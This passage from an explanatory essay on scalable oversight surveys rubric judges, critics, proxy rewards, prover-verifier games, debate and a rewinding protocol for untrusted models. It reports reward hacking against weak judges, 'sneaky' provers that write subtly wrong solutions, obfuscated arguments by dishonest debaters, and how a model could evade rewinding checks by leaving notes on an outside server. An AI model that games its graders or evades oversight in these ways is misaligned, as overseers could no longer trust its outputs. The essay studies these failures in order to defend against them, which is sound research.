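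Both have a point, because an olympiad proof is crisp but slow to check. The results suggest that developers can now train on such tasks without a simple answer key. They aren't evidence of transfer to fuzzy tasks, and OpenAI didn't explain where its training signal came from. If anything, they count slightly against the optimistic argument, because OpenAI would not have needed a new technique if training on easily checked answers had carried over to proofs by itself.

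### Why the need might come sooner

Bowkis and colleagues argue that capabilities research has a short feedback loop, in which researchers train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. Alignment researchers have no such loop, because they can't safely deploy a model to find out whether it does something harmful, and have to infer this from proxies.

Leike is less pessimistic. One of his examples is automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke misbehaviour in another and a third judges the record. Anthropic's models improved a lot by this measure over six months of 2025. He adds that his colleagues spend only a very small part of their alignment research time on decisions that require research taste. A commenter on his essay disputes that such decisions can be separated from the rest of the work, arguing that even writing code for an experiment involves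 choosing what to plot and which patterns to mention.

But that is also true of capabilities research, so the two fields differ in degree. The claimed direction of that difference seems right to me, though neither side measures how much training with verifiable rewards has sped up either field.

There is better evidence that models became capable of difficult work earlier than expected. Alexander Wei recalled that in 2021 he had forecast a score of 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and had thought other forecasters too optimistic. Instead, his own team's model won olympiad gold. Brown, who studied mathematics at university, said that he couldn't grade its proofs, so OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade each one. The model had overtaken some of its developers but not the specialists, much as in the sandwiching design, except that here the situation arose in practice. This evidence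 comes from only one field, though, and mathematics suits training with checkers unusually well.

Outcome rewards leave a model's reasoning unsupervised, but they don't necessarily make it worse. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines this using 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of problems that a program can score, and models not previously trained with outcome rewards. It measures whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning and whether someone else could check that reasoning. On tasks like advanced geometry, training tended to produce concrete calculations that did well on both measures, but it doesn't reliably have this effect. Developers can also score the reasoning along with the answer, as DeepSeek did for harmlessness in R1, though this may make the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence of what the model is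 doing.

### Oversight as a matter of cost

Buck Shlegeris, in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, thinks the main use of these methods is to get better judgements from the same amount of human time. In the cases he considers central, people could understand any single action by an AI if they spent long enough on it, but the AI takes far too many actions for them to do this each time. He thinks this use is missed when oversight is treated as something people either can or cannot do, as both earlier arguments tend to treat it.

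A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer employs 20 experts for 2,000 hours a year each, or 40,000 hours in total. The time available for each judgement depends on how many the training needs:

| Judgements needed | Expert time for each |
|---|---|
| 5.3 million, as in DeepSeek's R1-Zero training | 27 seconds |
| 100,000, about the most that Ye and Benton's direct training used | 24 minutes |
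| 1,000 | 40 hours |

Assessing a research plan takes more than 27 seconds, though 40 hours would be more than enough. Shlegeris therefore wants to know how efficiently very capable models will learn from each label. If they learn from few examples, developers could pay for a small number of excellent judgements instead of millions of cheap ones. Results from Yin and colleagues hint that models may need more examples to learn conversation. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 chat prompts raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.8 to 61.2, while the MATH500 score rose by less than 3 points. The larger sets also meant more training steps, so the number of prompts may not be the cause.

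Shlegeris distinguishes between having too few judgements and getting them too late. An agent that has to wait for a reviewer before each risky step loses much of its usefulness, and training works worse when labels arrive after the model has changed. Adding reviewers doesn't always shorten the delay. Brown points out that if a model thinks about a problem for a month, testing it on that problem also takes a month.

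On this view, checkers affect the urgency of scalable oversight in both directions. They judge tasks that have clear right answers with almost no human effort, so experts can spend their time on the rest. They also help produce agents that do more work, and that work takes longer to review. Whether the problem grows depends on which effect is larger, and none of the experiments above measures that.

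Shlegeris expects that the first models to pose serious risks won't be much smarter than people. A developer could then judge any one of their actions by spending the whole project's budget on it, but not all of them. Such intensive review works less well for the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues most, because experts who share a mistaken belief may only become more confident in it when given 40 hours instead of 24 minutes.

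Present evidence supports the optimistic argument's claim that checkers can train some very valuable skills, and partly supports its claim that these skills carry over to fuzzy tasks that people judge well. The argument also assumes that checkers reward what people want, which is false for a good deal of code. The argument for greater urgency is right that outcome rewards don't supervise reasoning, and the olympiad results show that models are overtaking some of their supervisors in at least one field. The disagreement largely depends on two untested claims: that skill carries over to tasks people judge wrongly, and that training on checkable tasks speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research.

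## Rewards for tasks that no program can check

Besides relying on skill to carry over from checkable tasks, developers can train directly on tasks that no program can check, if something else supplies the reward. In RLHF, the reward comes from a model trained on people's preferences, but DeepSeek found such models vulnerable to reward hacking. Newer methods give the judge a narrower task, such as comparing an answer with a reference, checking it against a list of criteria or testing for one suspected fault.

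### Judging against a reference answer

Some questions have an agreed answer that a program can't recognise, because people can word it in many ways. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analysed exam questions and found that simple rules could check only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the questions from a wide range of subjects.

A judge model is a language model that scores another model's work, and it can cope with differences in wording. In the published version of the paper, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a judge the question, the last line of the response and an expert's reference answer. The judge outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Its uncertainty can also serve as a graded reward:

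$$r = \frac{p(1)}{p(0) + p(1)}$$

If the judge puts a probability of 0.6 on 1 and 0.2 on 0, the reward is 0.75. The reference makes the judge's job much easier, since without one it has to find the mistakes by itself. Two large models agreed almost perfectly on whether answers matched the reference, and both agreed strongly with people on 500 sampled cases.

On 6,000 college exam questions, a model trained with rule-based rewards scored 24.2%, and one trained with graded rewards from a small judge model scored 31.2%. However, Qwen2.5-72B marked the exam, and the small judge was trained on Qwen2.5-72B's judgments, so answers that one rates highly would probably get high marks from the other too. With a related training algorithm, the small judge's advantage over rules was 3.7 points on the exam, 2.3 on general benchmarks and 1.0 on mathematics benchmarks. The small judge probably helps, but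 by less than the 7-point difference in the first comparison.

Programs and learned judges tend to make opposite mistakes. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared several checkers on 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to check automatically. The last column below is the average reward for right answers minus the average reward for wrong ones, which is the quantity $1-\alpha-\beta$ from the discussion of faulty tests.

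| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict matching program | 10.1% | 0.3% | 9.8 |
| Better matching program | 68.4% | 0.0% | 68.4 |
| Judge model with a reference | 49.5% | 6.3% | 43.2 |
| Reward model, low pass mark | 91.7% | 46.4% | 45.3 |
| Reward model, high pass mark | 62.4% | 18.1% | 44.3 |

The well-written program gave the clearest signal, even on problems chosen to be difficult for programs. Tao and colleagues then combined the two kinds of checker. The program determines whether an answer passes, and the reward model only ranks answers within the passing group and within the failing group. This produces a training signal even when every answer to a question fails, though the ranking then depends on the reward model alone. On a test of hard-to-check mathematics, the combination scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 for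 the program alone and 54.6 for the reward model alone.

### Using the probability of the right answer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use no judge. The model writes a chain of thought, and the training software then inserts the reference answer where the model's own answer would go. The reward is the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer after that chain of thought. If this probability is 0.8 after one chain of thought and 0.3 after another, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.3.

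When only one string of text counts as correct, this probability equals the average reward a checker would give if the model answered many times from the same reasoning. It is also less noisy than checking a single answer. But if the reference answer is 8/5 and the model's reasoning leads to 1.6, the reward is low even though the answer is right. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose answers were shorter than seven tokens.

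On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the 8-billion-parameter model trained without a judge scored 67.2%, against 65.9% for one trained with a judge. At the two smaller sizes, the methods scored within half a point of each other. So a judge seems unnecessary for short answers, but someone still has to supply the correct answers. The method would not work for a story or a research plan, because there are countless good ones and the probability of any exact text is tiny.

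### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric divides "good" into separate criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) write a different rubric for each question and have a judge model decide whether the response meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. A pitfall criterion, which a response meets by avoiding a common mistake, has a weight of 0.9.

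Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor burn at home, and two answers receive these verdicts from a lenient judge:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Says to cover the burn with a clean dressing | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Mentions pain relief | 0.3 | No | Yes |
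| Avoids recommending ice | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | **3.9 in total** | **2.9/3.9 = 0.74** | **3.9/3.9 = 1.00** |

In fact, answer B says to cool the burn under running water but not for how long, and it falsely claims that every burn needs antibiotics. Training on these scores would still favour B. A strict judge would not give B the points for the first criterion, and B's score would fall to 2.9/3.9, the same as A's. But the judge couldn't mark B down for the claim about antibiotics, because no criterion mentions them. An answer can therefore score too high because the judge makes mistakes or because the rubric has gaps, and a better judge fixes only the mistakes.

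Gunjal and colleagues had strong models write 7 to 20 criteria per question, using reference answers as a stand-in for expert guidance. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10 worked better than adding up the weights of the criteria each answer met.

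Training with a judge that had a rubric raised scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, by up to 31% relative to training with a judge that had none. On a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain was 7%. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded HealthBench, so part of the 31% could come from the model learning to write answers that it scores highly. This is less likely to explain the multiple-choice gain.

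### How training exploits rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers but did not influence training. At each checkpoint, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and measured how many of them all three panel models rejected.

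With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of medical criteria by the panel's standard. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy once a model is training against it.

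The weak judge made three kinds of mistakes, each about a third of the total. It counted a requirement as met when the answer met only part of it, as with the missing 20 minutes above. It gave credit for things the answer only implied. It also accepted a related idea in place of the one the criterion required. The strong judge made the same mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

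The training reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so it gave no warning of any of this. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were when the rubric was removed. This gap should shrink as the model learns the rubric. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

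Their most worrying result concerns gaps in the rubric. Even after training with the stronger judge, strong models grading with the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong models grading without it preferred the original. Like answer B, the trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The graders without the rubric are also models and could be wrong, but a loss of factual accuracy is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

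*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, the same breakdown used earlier for a human grade. The bias depends on features of the answer, such as extra length, flattery or a claim to have met the criteria. Training can therefore increase the bias along with the quality, or increase only the bias.

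Researchers have proposed fixes at different stages. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects faults in the rubric before training starts, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each step, so the rubric keeps changing. *CARE* (2026) rewrites criteria that the model has learned to exploit and adds new ones for faults that the rubric missed. *MetaRubric* (2026) also revises criteria in response to the model's errors and changes their weights.

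Rewording a rubric doesn't always improve a judge's grading, though. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge of code quality matched the expert's grade exactly on 46.3% of 54 software projects. Four rounds of rewriting its rubric didn't help, and the only improvement came from fixing the order in which the judge produced its output.

### A critic that looks for the fault

The author of a rubric has to anticipate faults before seeing the answer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, train a second model, the critic, to find one afterwards:

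1. The model being trained, called the generator, writes something, such as a short biography.
2. The critic names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false date.
3. An outside validator tests that one point, for example by looking it up in Wikipedia.
4. If the fault is real, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the generator earns 1 and the critic 0.

A rubric allows good points to make up for bad ones. If one of the 30 claims in a biography is false, a judge that averages over the claims scores it 0.97, but a good critic finds the false claim and reduces the reward to 0. A good critic could also question the antibiotics in answer B, even though they aren't in the rubric.

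In the test with eight-sentence biographies, the model trained with the critic got 88.9% of its claims right, compared with 86.7% for a model trained by checking every claim. Training with the critic took 77,000 checks instead of 439,000. Wu and colleagues also used the method for code, where the critic proposes a test case. They got slightly better average scores than two existing methods while training on 9% as many problems.

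They then tried removing parts of the system on a smaller model. When the validator gave random verdicts, accuracy fell to 60.7%, below the 61.9% the model had without any training. With a fixed critic, which didn't learn, accuracy reached 82.5%, slightly above the 81.7% with a learning critic. But the model's biographies contained an average of 17.8 correct facts instead of 21.6, so it had raised its score partly by saying less. In the code experiments, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, as the generator learned to avoid the faults this critic looked for.

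The critic reduces the work of checking by choosing what to check, but the method still needs a validator that can determine whether the chosen point is correct. Wu and colleagues expect the method to work for stories and scientific writing too, though it isn't clear what the validator would be for a story. For a plan to detect scheming in a capable model, the critic might well pick the right thing to check, but nobody could look up the answer.

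### Keeping a proxy in line with an expert

When no such validator exists, the best available judge may be a human expert with little time. Ye and Benton study how much a small amount of that time can achieve. Most of the grades come from a proxy reward, a signal that is easier to obtain than the expert's judgement and stands in for it. Claude Opus 4.1 again plays the expert for stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 does so for experiment plans. The expert writes a critique of each piece before scoring it out of 100.

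The proxy in each experiment started as a copy of the model being trained, which was Qwen3-8B for stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 for plans. Training directly on the expert's scores gained 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton treat these gains as the performance gap that cheaper methods should recover.

Training against the proxy at first raised the expert's score too. Within a few hundred steps the expert's score started to fall while the proxy's continued to rise, which is called over-optimisation. Even with the best moment to stop chosen by checking with the expert, an unchanged proxy recovered only 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans. To do better, Ye and Benton repeated a cycle:

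1. Train the model against the proxy.
2. Regularly ask the expert to grade a small sample of the model's work.
3. Stop when the expert's score falls.
4. Collect the expert's written feedback on the model's latest work, use it to update the proxy, and continue.

They updated the proxy either through in-context learning, which changes only the proxy's prompt, for example by adding a rubric based on the expert's critiques, or through fine-tuning, which trains the proxy to grade as the expert does. Fine-tuned proxies were robust enough to update on a fixed schedule, without waiting for the expert's score to fall.

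| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged proxy | 8% of the gap | 39% |
| Proxy updated through its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned proxy | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For the plans, updating the prompt did no better than leaving the proxy alone. Four percent of an 18-point gap is less than a point, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so the two results are best treated as equal. For stories, the first rubric update helped, but later ones added little because the proxy soon gave nearly everything top marks. Adding graded examples to the prompt mostly worked less well than rubrics, although for stories a separate set of examples for each topic also recovered about 35%.

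Fine-tuning clearly worked better, and much of its advantage came from the expert's written critiques. After every update, a proxy that learned only from the expert's numerical scores broke down within 200 training steps. Proxies that learned only from the critiques did as well as those that learned from both. This is encouraging, since human experts may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a plan than to score it consistently to the nearest point.

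The expert also has to give feedback on the model's recent work. When Ye and Benton restarted story training from the beginning, proxies that had learned from the expert's feedback on stories from later in training recovered the whole gap. A proxy that had learned only from feedback on the untrained model's stories did not, presumably because the later stories had faults that the early ones lacked.

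A tenfold saving would give the 20 experts in the earlier calculation four hours for each judgement instead of 24 minutes.

### What a model expert leaves out

These percentages measure how highly the expert model, Opus 4.5, scores the plans. When the fine-tuned proxy recovers 100% of the gap, Opus 4.5 scores the plans as highly as those produced by training directly on its own scores. Nobody ran the planned experiments to see whether researchers would learn anything from them. If Opus 4.5 overrates a certain kind of plan, the proxy learns to overrate it too, and the recovery still counts as complete.

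The expert's scale has the same limitation. Its instructions define 50 as a plan that a median alignment researcher might write and 100 as the work of a world-class one. The 18-point gain therefore depends on how Opus 4.5 applies that scale, and real researchers might score the plans differently.

A model is also more convenient than a human expert because it can write thousands of detailed critiques to the same instructions without tiring. Human experts disagree with each other, change their minds and may keep their comments short. Ye and Benton acknowledge that their set-up simplifies real expert preferences, which may also make those preferences easier to copy. For the plans, the expert, the proxy and the model in training are all Claude models and may share ways of judging that a human researcher does not. A trial with human experts could show how much these differences matter, at least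 for tasks that people judge well.

### Existing judgement, spread further

Leike reported less encouraging results from his own team in *Alignment is not solved*, a few months before that paper. The team had made very little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, and he could only guess why. He suggested that the tasks for which it had labels may not benefit from reasoning, which would leave its techniques with little to improve.

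Ye and Benton's results don't settle whether that guess is right, because both of their models reasoned before writing and neither was compared with a model that didn't. The two accounts also don't have to conflict, since Leike named neither the tasks nor the size of any effect, and Ye and Benton chose tasks on which they assume the expert is a good judge. Their experiments do show that a model can improve a lot on a fuzzy task once a dependable grader is available. Leike's team might have got stuck for lack of such a grader rather than for lack of reasoning.

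Leike suggests that in some areas researchers could write a rubric, optimise against it and refine it until it is hard to exploit. The evidence so far is mixed. Ye and Benton found that rewriting the rubric stopped helping after the first round, though their proxy was a small model. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger judge prevents many errors but misses problems the rubric doesn't cover. Researchers can refine the rubric only if someone notices that the answers are getting worse, and this step fails on tasks that are hard to supervise.

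Each of these methods takes its standard of quality from an outside source: an answer key for the reference-based methods, Wikipedia or a test run for the critic, and Opus for the proxy. Rubrics seem the most likely to add something of their own. In one comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, training with a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer gave a HealthBench score of 23.9%. Using rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers gave 32.0%, and using reference-based rubrics gave 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% from physicians' own rubrics. Breaking the judgement into parts apparently helped even without expert answers. But the models that wrote the rubrics were stronger than the judge, so the rubrics also passed on knowledge that the judge lacked.

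Making expert judgement go further is still valuable. If Shlegeris is right that the main problem is too little expert time, a proxy that needs a tenth as many expert gradings solves a good part of it. The proxy helps much less with errors that the experts share, because it learns from their feedback and will repeat those errors on every plan the model writes.

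## Solutions and arguments that a weaker checker can follow

Experts can also check more work in the same time when each piece is easier to check. A mathematician may need minutes to check a well-written proof but a day to check an equally correct one that is badly written. Legibility is how easily a weaker checker, human or model, can follow a solution and accurately judge whether it is correct.

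Legibility is separate from correctness, since a right answer can come with an unreadable derivation and a clear solution can contain a mistake. It applies to the solution the model delivers, not to the private chain of thought behind it, which may be in any shorthand. Monitoring the chain of thought is a different problem. A reader must be able to check a legible solution, but the solution need not report how the model found the answer.

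### A small verifier and a prover with two roles

By July 2024, two months before o1, OpenAI had evidence that training on outcomes alone can make a model's solutions harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, included several approaches to each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as this training went on. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

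To prevent this, the team used a prover–verifier game, an idea that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier scores how likely each one is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pre-training compute. The prompt gives the prover one of two roles. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover should write incorrect ones that it also accepts. Training proceeds in rounds:

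1. A fresh copy of the verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. A fresh copy of the prover trains in both roles against this verifier.
3. The new prover's solutions join the examples for the next round's verifier.

The reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution lies above the average for other solutions to the same problem. An answer key determines whether the solution is correct. For a score 0.8 above average, the rewards are:

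| Verifier's score | Solution | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 above average | Correct | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.8 above average | Incorrect | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Average or below | Either | −1 | −1 |

The last row pushes the helpful prover towards legibility. The prover loses a full point for a correct solution that scores no better than average, just as it would for an incorrect one, so it has to write solutions that a much weaker model can recognise as correct.

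The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler with each round. An early solution to a problem about selling lemonade contained speculation about the seller's relatives instead of a calculation. Late in round 3, the prover wrote an orderly solution to a problem about two flatmates painting 1,150 square feet, with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet. It gave 1,150/400 as 3.25, rounded up to four gallons and concluded that each flatmate owed $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each. Training on mistakes like this one makes a verifier harder to fool.

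### The legibility tax

In the main human test, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgements. By the end of training, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. But the prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. The accuracy lost by training for solutions that people can check is called the legibility tax.

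Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model also helped people. The evidence is much stronger for the helpful prover than for the sneaky one. Contractors found the sneaky prover's later mistakes harder to spot, but this was a pilot with ten people who judged the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the result.

The method also needs a suitable gap in compute between the prover and the verifier. Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute gave similar results. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool when the two had equal compute. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

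They also suspected that they had overestimated the tax, because the same text had to serve as both the model's reasoning and its explanation. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a justification that people can check. Reasoning models such as o1 soon made part of this standard by separating the chain of thought from the answer. This separation alone doesn't make the answer legible, because rewarding correct results doesn't train the model to explain them well.

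The loss of readability soon appeared at a larger scale in DeepSeek's R1-Zero. DeepSeek responded by rewarding the model for keeping to one language, which addressed one symptom the developers had noticed. A more general method would have to make text easier to follow without anyone listing in advance what makes it hard.

### Work that a weaker model can continue

*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) counts a solution as intelligible to a weaker model if that model can take over at random points without causing the solution to fail. The paper adapts the idea from chess, where researchers had trained a strong program to win alongside a weaker partner.

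During tandem training, a strong "senior" model and a frozen "junior" model write each solution together. A coin toss before each word decides which model writes it, so a model writes only two words in a row on average. A program checks the final answer, and training makes the senior more likely to produce text like the text in successful solutions. If the senior uses notation that the junior misunderstands, the junior will probably spoil the solution, and none of its text will be reinforced. After training, the senior works alone.

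West and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of 8,792 grade-school mathematics problems, with two versions of the small model Llama-2-7B. The senior had trained on the set's worked solutions and solved 39% of the test problems. It had also learned from those solutions to repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets. The junior, an ordinary chat version, solved 24% and didn't use the brackets.

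Before tandem training, 99% of the senior's answers contained the brackets, and within 20 training updates none did. When the junior worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the senior also switched from English to the junior's language, within 80 updates for Bulgarian and 50 for the others. In a control run on solutions that the senior wrote alone, 99% of answers still contained the brackets, so reinforcement learning by itself doesn't explain the change.

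The senior's accuracy fell to about 30% with the English-speaking junior, but much of this apparent legibility tax came from a crude training method. Accuracy also fell in the control run, from 40% to 34%. When West and colleagues changed the method to penalise failed solutions and give less weight to the junior's words, the brackets still disappeared and accuracy stayed at about 40%.

Imitation may explain part of the change in style. The simpler method reinforced every word of a successful solution, including the junior's, so it partly trained the senior to write like the junior. In the improved run with the English-speaking junior, the brackets disappeared even though the junior's words carried a fifth of the weight, so imitation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

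It is harder to say how much this helps oversight. Brackets and languages are easy to measure, but removing them doesn't show that a reader would catch the wrong quotient in the paint problem. A junior could accept 3.25 and continue smoothly from there. Training would give that solution no reward, but only because the program has an answer key. West and colleagues also didn't test whether people found the solutions easier to check.

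### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Debate is meant for questions without an answer key. In its recursive form, one debater splits a claim into smaller claims, the opponent chooses one to challenge, and the process repeats until a human judge can settle what remains. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. The opponent disputes what one function returns, then how a library behaves, until the judge only has to check which version of the library is installed.

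Debate works only if the opponent can find the flaw in a dishonest argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which had appeared in debate experiments. A dishonest debater can split a claim into parts so that one part must be false but neither side can tell which.

A standard test quickly shows that a large product of two secret primes isn't prime, but finding its factors could take longer than anyone can wait. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. The honest opponent knows that this is false but can't tell which range to challenge. If each chosen range is split into ten again, then after six rounds random guessing finds the flaw in one debate in a million. The dishonest debater wins nearly every time, so training rewards this kind of argument.

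An earlier protocol avoided the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. That gives up the main attraction of recursive debate, which is that nobody has to write or read most of the argument.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead let the opponent express uncertainty. A prover makes the claim and splits it, and an estimator only has to give probabilities:

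1. The estimator states how likely the main claim is to be true.
2. The prover splits the claim into parts, and the estimator gives probabilities for them, including how they depend on each other.
3. The prover chooses a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that part in turn. It gains if the estimator's new probabilities move in the predicted direction and loses if they move the other way.
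5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining small claim, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator was wrong.

In the prime number example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is 90% likely to be true, which is consistent with a zero probability that all ten are true. To gain anything, the prover must find a probability that is badly wrong, but it can't tell which claim is false either. It will probably choose a true one, for which the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the estimator does the same in another round, the error falls to about one point, so the dishonest prover gains almost nothing.

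The proof shows that an honest prover can always secure a certain minimum average reward, whatever the estimator does. It also shows that for every prover, even one that obfuscates, there is an estimator that needs not much more computation than the prover and limits the prover's average reward roughly in proportion to how often its answers are right.

The honest prover's guarantee depends on two assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every question it raises, and its argument must be stable. If each part's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$, stability requires that

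$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A small $\rho$ means the conclusion doesn't depend heavily on any small set of parts. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies is enough to remove the majority, which gives $\rho = 4$. A proof that needs all ten of its steps has $\rho = 10$, because if one step chosen at random fails, each step has only a 0.1 probability of changing, but the conclusion always fails.

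The amount of training needed depends on $\rho$, because a useful training signal takes on the order of $\rho^d$ debates with $d$ rounds each. With six rounds, that is about 4,000 debates for $\rho = 4$ and a million for $\rho = 10$, which is no better than guessing where the flaw is. If developers assume a small $\rho$, the protocol rejects ten-step proofs whether or not they are sound. An estimator can dismiss a sound proof the same way it dismissed the false argument about the prime, by claiming that one step is wrong without identifying which. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using formal proofs for mathematical claims and keeping debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence, though evidence with shared errors raises a further difficulty.

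The estimator's computation also includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so in practice each split can have only a few parts.

The theorem proves that a suitable estimator exists but doesn't supply a method for training one. The procedure in the proof needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it on the questions that matter, where those answers are unknown. Whether ordinary training would find such an estimator is an open empirical question. An earlier version of the paper also defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who found and fixed the error became co-authors on the July 2026 version.

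### Rewinding a model that nobody trusts

Debate relies on at least one of the two models arguing honestly. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, object that overseers need help most when they can't trust any model. Their protocol uses one untrusted model. Overseers can restore the model to an earlier state so that it doesn't remember what they asked after that point, which is rarely possible with a human witness.

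One of their examples is a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. To use the protocol, someone must first write the task as a fixed procedure that combines the answers to many small questions. A person could answer any of these questions but not all of them. In simplified form, the check then works like this:

1. The model carries out the procedure and prepares a record of every small question, its answer and how the answers combine. It stores the record in a redundant code, which makes false records easier to detect.
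2. The checker saves the model's state.
3. The checker asks for one entry, restores the saved state, asks for another and continues in this way.
4. The checker tests whether the entries fit together and puts a random sample of the small questions to a person.
5. It accepts the result only if every test succeeds.

Without rewinding, a dishonest model could adjust each reply to fit the earlier ones. After a rewind, its reply can't depend on the other questions, so it does no better than if it had written the whole record in advance.

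The guarantee requires the procedure to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers to the small questions are wrong. So if the model reports a false result with a consistent record, more than a share $\varepsilon$ of its answers must be wrong. The probability that a random sample of $t$ answers contains no wrong ones is then at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, checking 44 answers brings this probability below 1%, whether the procedure contains a thousand questions or a million.

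For the whole protocol, an honest model always passes, and a dishonest one, however powerful, passes a single run with probability at most one third. Over five runs, the probability that it passes them all is at most 1 in 243. The number of human judgements grows with $1/\varepsilon$ rather than with the size of the task. The honest model's work is proportional to the size of the procedure, which the checker has to read through once beforehand.

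Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. A weak classifier that saw six pixels at a time replaced the person, and the procedure was a majority vote over its answers on many such views. With 67 million views, the checker needed a median of 80 of the classifier's judgements and about an eighth of the time needed to run the procedure directly. The model being checked needed about 60 times as long as running the procedure directly. Below roughly seven million views, checking took longer than redoing the work. Human judgements take far longer to get than the stored answers used in this test, so in real use checking should save time with far fewer views.

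The protocol fails if the model can leave notes somewhere the checker doesn't rewind, such as on an outside server. It also saves little on a long proof in which every step matters, because one wrong step spoils the proof and a small sample would probably miss it. Such proofs are a poor fit for prover–estimator debate too. Majority votes suit both methods much better, but it isn't clear how many important research questions can be written as majority votes.

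### Convincing and correct

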